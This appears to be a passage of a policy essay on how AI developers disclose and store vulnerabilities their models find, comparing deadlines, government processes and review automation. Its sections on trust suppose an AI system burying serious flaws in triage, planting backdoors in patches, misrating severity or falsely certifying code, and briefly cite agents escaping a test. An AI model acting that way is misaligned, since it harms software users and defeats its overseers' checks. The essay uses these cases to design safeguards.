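For an AI developer, the theft of EternalBlue matters more than the NSA's use of it for spying. The stolen exploit would have done the same harm if the NSA had kept it only to help Microsoft write a patch. The NSA reduced the harm because it knew what it had lost and told Microsoft. A developer that holds details of thousands of flaws in hundreds of projects would have to work out quickly which ones a thief had taken, then warn every affected maintainer.

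### Is an AI developer like a spy agency?

An AI developer differs from the NSA mainly in having no spying mission, so it doesn't lose a source of intelligence each time it reports a flaw. The NSA's main reason for keeping EternalBlue secret therefore doesn't apply to an AI developer.

A developer still has commercial interests. Anthropic's vulnerability counts advertise its models, and it sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A developer might tell paying customers about a flaw in shared software before everyone else, or give a big customer extra time to fix an embarrassing flaw. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has done this. But the equities process at least includes agencies with opposing interests, whereas a company decides alone what to do with its findings.

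Some of a developer's customers have a spying mission. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks, even though the company is on a federal blacklist (CPO Magazine). A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers. Taking part is voluntary, and the order requires agreed limits on use and disclosure.

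An agency with such a model can search for flaws itself, so it doesn't need the developer's list. Any flaw it finds should go through the equities process, because the government found it. A flaw that a developer hands over in confidence is a harder case, because the exception for non-disclosure agreements might apply.

A developer isn't fully independent of its government either. In *Claude Mythos #2*, Zvi quotes Anthropic as saying that it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models.

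An agency that discloses a flaw has to find a replacement, which takes skilled people a long time, whereas a developer still has the model, which can find more. A developer therefore needs rules about who may run the model on whose code, as well as rules about its list of unfixed flaws. In June 2026 Anthropic announced about 150 more partner organisations for Project Glasswing. It requires each new partner to meet its security standards, but each may build up its own list of unfixed flaws.

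No AI developer has a charter from outside the company or a board that can overrule it. Outside firms check whether Anthropic's findings are real, but they don't decide when to disclose them. The government's equities process is a modest standard, since most of its results are secret too. But it does require a yearly review of each flaw the government has withheld, and developers could copy that rule.

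In *After the Flood*, Michael Daniel (2026) argues that the coming wave of AI-found vulnerabilities requires the US to change its process for keeping flaws for offensive use. Agencies can properly debate 39 flaws a year, but not several thousand. With that many, they would have to disclose most automatically and debate only the few that someone wants to keep.

### Deadlines and who can extend them

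AI developers publish their own disclosure rules. The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with the rules of Google's Project Zero and the policy OpenAI published in June 2025.

| | Time from report to publication | If attackers are already using the flaw | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | Anthropic |
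| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 7 days | Google |
| OpenAI, 2025 policy | No fixed period | No fixed period | OpenAI |

Until January, Anthropic's limit is also 90 days. After a patch comes out, the company generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

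If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about how serious a flaw is, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's judgement. That is sensible, because maintainers know how people use their software. But under the new policy, calling a flaw moderate also gives the maintainer 15 more days.

The broadest exception allows Anthropic to depart from its timeline whenever it finds "a compelling security-related reason". Some such freedom is necessary, because a flaw in a heart pump may take longer to fix than one in a website, and publishing it on day 30 could endanger patients. But the wording would also cover a government's request for more time to exploit a flaw, and outsiders might never learn of the request. A stricter rule would require the company to record each exception and the reason for it, and to show the record to an outside reviewer.

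OpenAI's open-ended approach is easier on volunteers who maintain software in their spare time. But it also puts less pressure on vendors that would prefer to do nothing, and Project Zero adopted deadlines because of such vendors.

All these deadlines start only when the developer reports the flaw, so they don't limit how long it can wait before reporting. Suppose a model finds a flaw on 1 February and the developer reports it on 1 June. With a 30-day limit, the details come out on 1 July, 150 days after the discovery. Anthropic aims to notify maintainers "as soon as possible", but its policy sets no maximum delay. Anthropic also promises not to send a project more reports than its maintainers can handle, which protects them but lets a finding wait indefinitely without breaking any deadline. Most of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities haven't yet reached a maintainer.

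A second clock could start when a person confirms the flaw. If the developer hasn't reported it within, say, 30 days, someone outside the company would have to review the delay. Because the clock would start only at confirmation, the developer wouldn't have to send maintainers thousands of unchecked guesses.

### When the law decides who hears first

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not a patch exists. The rule also bars people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

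Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In the US process, agencies argue about a flaw that one of them already has, whereas China's rule brings flaws to the government, usually before most users can protect themselves.

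The rule has had consequences for companies. A researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw to the software's developers in November 2021. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

An AI developer that reports a flaw to a supplier covered by the rule should assume that the Chinese government will know about it within two days. If the flaw is in a library used worldwide, telling every supplier at once could give a spy agency time to use it against everyone still waiting for a patch. Excluding the Chinese suppliers would leave their customers exposed instead.

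The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower reporting duty, which took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report only if it learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, or if a severe incident affects the product's security. For an exploited flaw, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

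Most AI-found vulnerabilities fall outside the European duty because nobody is known to be exploiting them. Attackers are already using the flaws it does cover, so a leak of those reports would do less harm than a leak of China's, though it could still do some. In 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the law would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which could be stolen or misused for spying.

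In July 2026 the United States launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI. The White House (2026) said it had already begun to collect and rank them. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Defense Department. An official told reporters that the clearinghouse would also search for flaws using commercial models, including Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

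Gold Eagle sends selected reports to VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains why the institute is a plausible custodian. It is a federally funded research centre that has to stay objective and free of conflicts of interest, and it generally can't compete with the companies that send it secrets. But it must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. At the end of July, the government hadn't published guidance on who could see the reports or how it would protect them.

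Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirmed findings and removed duplicates before they reached maintainers. But she warned that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities is a "juicy target", since a thief could break into one place instead of more than a thousand. She thinks the team at Carnegie Mellon has too few analysts for a programme this size, so reports could wait there for weeks or months.

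Companies have their own reasons not to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said there was little detail about how the law would protect a company that reports a flaw it hasn't fixed (GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). The main law protecting such sharing was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

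Gold Eagle would be much easier to trust with a promise that no agency may use a reported flaw for spying before users have a fix. Neither the executive order nor the launch announcement includes one.

*Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, calls for broader changes, including an updated equities process and independent verification of a model's abilities before its developer gives more people access. Rapid7 sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and would probably benefit from some of its proposals, but outside verification is still a good idea.

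### "Trust us"

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) mainly complains that outsiders can't check the project. He found it strange that Anthropic had reported so many flaws when almost none had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data and saw a big problem in the company just saying "trust us". He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, though this is hard for anyone to settle without the missing data.

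Anthropic replies that publishing details would endanger people whose software still has the flaws. This is a strong argument against publishing proofs, file names or descriptions of unfixed flaws, since a model can sometimes work out an exploit from a rough hint. The argument is much weaker for statistics, because Anthropic could, without helping attackers find a flaw, report how long it takes to tell maintainers about confirmed flaws, how often it grants exceptions and how many people can open the records.

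Whether to name the affected project before a fix exists is harder to decide. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. This gives companies that build on the product time to prepare. Anthropic's dashboard hid the project's name and the type of flaw until there was a fix, according to a message Alan Coopersmith of Oracle posted when the dashboard launched. Knowing the name helps an attacker very little when the product is as large as Windows, but if it is a library with 2,000 lines of code, the attacker could have a model read all of it within hours.

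Published hashes, which Anthropic already uses, give away neither the project nor the flaw. To protect them against guessing, a developer can add a long random number to each report before hashing it with a function such as SHA-256:

```
published value = SHA-256(report + random number)
```

Without the random number, an attacker could guess likely reports ("missing length check in this function") and hash each guess until one matched. The developer releases the number with the report once users have a fix, so others can check the hash.

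The date of the hash also proves that the developer knew about the flaw by then. If the developer published the hash on 1 March and reported the flaw on 1 June, everyone will eventually see that it waited 92 days. A developer could still hide a delay by not publishing the hash. To make this harder, the system could automatically publish a daily hash of everything the model produced, including candidates that people later rejected.

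An independent auditor then has to check what was hashed. The auditor could compare the model's raw output with the list of reported flaws, ask about every confirmed finding that is missing, and check whether customers' products got more time than competitors'. Much of this work needs only dates, names and access records, so the auditor could open a small random sample of the technical reports and leave the rest sealed. Otherwise, each audit would create another full copy that someone could steal.

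### Making the store less worth stealing

A developer can also organise the store so that a thief or dishonest insider gets as little as possible.

The developer could limit how much a thief can take by keeping a separate store for each vendor or project, with separate keys. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, or about six per project, so a thief who broke into an average project's store would get about six flaws instead of all of them. Separate stores make it harder to notice duplicates or the same mistake in many projects, so the developer would need a small shared index that leaves out the technical details. They also give little protection against an administrator who can open all of them.

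Keeping findings for less time leaves less to steal. Once the maintainer has the proof and confirms that it works, the developer could delete its own copy and keep only the hash and the dates. Investigators may still need the full logs, so the developer could move those to sealed offline storage, where they would be much harder to steal but slower to consult.

Split keys stop any one person from opening that storage. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each key-holder gets one point on the line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step:

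```
height at x = 7 + 3x
shares: (1, 10)   (2, 13)   (3, 16)
```

Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find its starting height, 7, but one holder can't, because lines with many different starting heights pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. The three holders might be the developer, an outside auditor and a university.

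Requiring two of three holders to open a report protects against a single dishonest insider or a government that pressures only one of the three. It doesn't protect a report while someone has it open to write the patch. It can also cause delays, so at least two holders have to be on call if the developer wants to meet a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

The AI agents that find the flaws should have limited access to the findings too. An agent that might break out of a closed test, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, shouldn't be able to read everything that it and other agents have found.

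A finding agent needs to read the code it is checking and submit a report, but it never needs to read other agents' reports. A patching agent needs one report at a time, and only until it finishes the patch. An ordinary program with fixed rules can pass the reports along and compare crashes to remove duplicates. At the end of each task, the developer should also copy the agent's working notes to the sealed logs and then erase the originals. Otherwise, the agents could slowly build a second, unguarded store of findings.

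## How much can be automated when reviewers are scarce

A check protects users only if someone has time to do it. Suppose a maintainer can spend 20 hours a week reviewing AI-written patches. Five patches get four hours each, but 40 get only half an hour each. If the longer review misses 10% of betrayals and the shorter one misses half (invented figures), the number that would get through if every patch were a betrayal is:

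```
 5 patches × 10% missed = 0.5
40 patches × 50% missed = 20
```

The maintainer now relies on the system's honesty 40 times as much, without ever having decided to trust it more.

### The load on maintainers

In 2025 OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month. It now receives as many as 70, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine. Over 12 months OpenSSL received just over 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a published CVE. Its engineers also had to read and answer the rest, and showing that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than confirming that someone can.

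Few projects have people to spare. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

The file-transfer program curl is an example of how the problem has shifted from false reports to the volume of accurate ones. In 2025 its maintainers received so many false AI-written reports that they stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026. By March the false reports had almost disappeared, and accurate ones were arriving faster than ever. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15% to 16% of reports are now real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. Many others identify ordinary bugs. A report arrived every 50 hours on average in 2025 and every 24 hours by April 2026, according to Elektroniktidningen's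 *Nödrop*, and 18 arrived on one day in May.

Better reports can take longer to handle, because a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says each report takes hours or days to assess, though the fix is usually quick. He also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

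Google still has trouble with invalid reports. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its reward programme for open-source software, because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027. Google pays for reports and curl no longer does, so the reward may attract careless submissions. But Stenberg mainly credits better tools for the improvement at curl, and other projects have noticed an improvement too.

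Duplicate reports add to reviewers' work. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Others agreed to receive findings that nobody had checked. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked findings, about seven in ten of its reports to maintainers.

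### Ninety-nine reports from thousands of findings

In November 2026 GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft described a pilot meant to reduce this work. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

The scanning tool, codenamed MDASH, comes from a Microsoft group that includes several members of Team Atlanta, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) explains how the tool filters its findings. "Auditor" agents mark suspicious code, and "debater" agents argue for and against each finding. Microsoft considers a finding more credible if a debater can't refute it. The tool also merges duplicates and tries to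 prove that the remaining flaws are real.

People did the remaining work, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). GitHub's security staff removed more duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the findings by hand and worked out fixes before anyone contacted a maintainer. This took about two days per project. Each project had 16 or 17 reports, so each report took roughly one person-hour if one researcher did the work, or seven if all seven worked full time.

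By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached a release. Attackers may already be able to read the 41 unreleased fixes. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that just understanding a report usually took 30 to 60 minutes, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes made the work much faster.

The 56% is far higher than the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November, when 629 of its 5,087 reported flaws, across all severities, had a known patch. But the pilot covered only six projects, all with support from a GitHub fund, while Anthropic's reports went to hundreds. The pilot's 55 fixed flaws also include any that maintainers fixed without using the suggested code. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, which covers a larger programme that also sends fixes, listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged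 fixes for 466 (23%), and fixes for another 213 were waiting.

The pilot's results give little information about the findings it discarded. If the tool produced at least 2,000 findings, no more than 5% became reports, and some of the rest may have been real flaws. In an earlier test, MDASH found all 21 planted flaws in a private program without a false alarm, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. This good result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 13%. Microsoft also hadn't published a false-alarm rate for real software.

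### Six jobs in order of trust

The table ranks six jobs an AI system could do, from the least trust needed to the most. Trust again means the chance that a betrayal passes the checks, multiplied by the harm it would do.

| Job | What people still check | What a betrayal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Report a flaw with a proof | They run the proof | Waste a maintainer's time |
| Triage: decide which reports people read | They can sample the rejected ones | Bury a serious flaw |
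| Propose a patch | They read it before accepting it | Add a backdoor that the reviewer misses |
| Merge patches automatically | They may notice a problem before release | Put a backdoor into the project |
| Install patches everywhere automatically | They see the effects afterwards | Harm every user at once |
| Certify code as clean | Almost nothing | Stop people from looking for the flaws that remain |

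When a bug report includes a proof, the maintainer can test the claim, so the finder's motives hardly matter. For its Chrome and Android bug bounty programmes, Google now prefers short reports with only a working example and anything else needed to confirm the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

Someone still has to decide whether the flaw matters. In May 2026 a Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, his team spent hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. An overloaded project might reasonably rank reporting higher, because an attacker could hide one urgent report among hundreds of plausible ones.

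When an AI system wrongly rejects a vulnerability report during triage, the effect is much the same as if it had withheld the vulnerability. Triage requires relatively little trust only if the rejected reports stay on file. If a reviewer reads 300 of 3,000 rejected reports, chosen at random, and finds nothing serious, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the rejected reports are serious. But if the system deliberately rejected a single report of a serious flaw, the sample had only a 10% chance of including it. For a project that never looks at rejected reports again, triage requires more trust than proposing patches, since a reviewer at least sees each patch.

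Severity ratings are part of triage, and curl now relies on them heavily. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, before there is a fix. Stenberg thinks there is little risk of someone posting a serious flaw by mistake, because researchers almost never understate what they find. People who want credit have little reason to understate a flaw, but a compromised model could rate a serious one as minor and so get it published before anyone could patch it.

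**Proposing a patch.** A patch changes the program, so a bad one can do more harm than a false report. Anthropic's OSS Scanner produced 45 findings about curl, and the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that one of the others had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it described. The maintainers noticed the error. Stenberg still wants reporters to send patches, because even an imperfect one saves work. If a patch is restricted to a form that a computer can verify, it needs little more trust than a proof.

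**Merging automatically** means that a patch can enter the project without anyone reading it. Most projects shouldn't allow this for ordinary patches yet. The security firm 1Password found that 49.3% of AI-written patches in its test left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. But automatically merging a restricted patch with a valid proof may be safer than merging an ordinary patch that a tired person has skimmed.

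If a patch is installed everywhere automatically, any mistake in it affects every user, with little time for anyone to notice first. This ranking assumes that nobody has reviewed the patch. If a competent person has, automatic installation requires little extra trust in the AI system, and browsers already update themselves this way.

**Certifying code as clean.** A clean scan is not a lasting guarantee that code is safe. The Mythos scan in May reported no memory-safety flaws in curl, but on 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one, found with the OSS Scanner. In rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The earlier scan may have missed it, or developers may have added it later. Nothing suggests that Mythos withheld it.

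Automatic installation could reasonably go last instead, because a bad update does harm directly, while a false certificate does harm only if people rely on it.

### The case for moving faster

Attackers sometimes have an exploit on the day a patch comes out, so every day a company spends testing the patch leaves its machines exposed. Companies also have more fixes to test. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar. Software made from many open-source parts takes even longer to patch, because each part needs its own patch and release, one after another (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

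Automation is easiest for companies that fix their own code. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They didn't have to wait for a volunteer in another organisation to accept each change.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier imagines much more automation, with AI agents continuously searching a network's software for vulnerabilities and patching each one as soon as they find it. Much of that software would be "instant", meaning that an AI system writes it on request for one person or organisation, who might delete it after use. A bad patch to such a program would affect few people, and the program would have no maintainers to review the patch.

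Schneier calls this a "truly optimistic" future. He is less confident that AI systems can patch old software than that they can find its flaws, because patching requires more testing and a broader understanding of the program. He suggests that an AI system could shorten the wait by testing updates on a copy of an organisation's network. He also warns that attackers will try to manipulate the defending AI systems, and that this problem may never be fully solved.

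### One bad update on every machine

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty update, which made its software look for a 21st input when there were only 20. The software read past the end of the list and crashed the machines. The update had passed an automatic check that also had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate.

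That was an accident, and everyone noticed it immediately. A backdoor sent through the same channel could reach as many machines without crashing any of them.

The better choice depends on how fast attackers move. Suppose a new patch fixes a flaw on a million machines, and attackers break into 0.1% of the unpatched ones each day. Ten days of testing would then cost about 10,000 machines. If a bad update would do similar harm to all million, testing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by more than 1 percentage point. If attackers break into 10% of the unpatched machines each day, ten days of testing would cost about 650,000, and installing immediately would almost certainly be better. (All these figures are invented.)

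This is a good reason to do most of the human review before the patch is public. Delay is less risky then because attackers can't yet study the patch, although another AI system may find the same flaw in the meantime. The curl team took this approach with the flaw that Tong reported. It brought the next release forward by two weeks but still took 29 days, because it didn't want to cause new problems by rushing.

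Installing a patch everywhere at once is also difficult. A large American power company asked curl's developers to update an old copy of their library on its Windows machines, and Stenberg (2026) had to refuse. Thousands of Windows programs use the library, many with their own copy, and only whoever built a copy can safely replace it. An AI system that automatically replaced all old copies could crash the programs that depend on them.

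### Staged release, rollback and a second model

In a staged release, the developer sends an update to a few machines first and waits to see whether problems appear before sending it to more. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of revealing it. A staged release would probably have spared most of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed.

But a staged release would not reveal a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret number, however large the group of users. It also gives attackers the patch on the first day, while most users are still waiting for it. For a serious flaw, the developer may therefore have to shorten the stages to a few hours, which leaves less time for faults to appear.

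Rollback means returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. It is useful for accidents if the machine can still start. Many of CrowdStrike's customers had to repair computers by hand because the machines kept crashing before they could receive the fix. Rollback also restores the original vulnerability, which attackers by then know about. If attackers have already used a backdoor to copy a hospital's records, removing the backdoor won't get the records back.

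A second AI model could review patches when no person is available. If two models each miss 10% of bad patches and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second model misses half of the bad patches the first one missed, 5% get past both. To make shared mistakes less likely, the reviewing model should come from a different developer and get only the code, without the first model's explanation, which might persuade it to accept a bad patch. Text hidden in the code could still mislead both models.

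The curl project uses AI reviewers on proposed changes, and Stenberg says they regularly catch mistakes, but people still review the changes too.

### Making the most of the reviewers there are

More reviewers would help, but they are hard to find. In March 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised $12.5 million for open-source security. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said grants alone wouldn't solve the problem, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that curl's security team is hard to enlarge because the work is mostly secret and needs unusual skills. Handling minor flaws in public lets more people help but gives attackers more time to exploit them.

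A project can also stop accepting vulnerability reports for a while. The curl maintainers did this in July 2026 and came back rested. They knew of no emergency during the break, though Stenberg acknowledged that it was too early to tell whether attackers had benefited. A month without reports is risky, but it can reduce the risk that the security team quits.

Otherwise, maintainers have to choose which patches to spend their time on. The maintainer with 20 hours and 40 patches could automatically merge those that fit a template and come with a valid proof. If 22 qualify, about the same share as the competition flaws that seemed to suit a template, the other 18 get 67 minutes each instead of 30. If five of those 18 change how the program handles passwords or encryption, the maintainer could spend two hours on each and have about 46 minutes each for the remaining 13.
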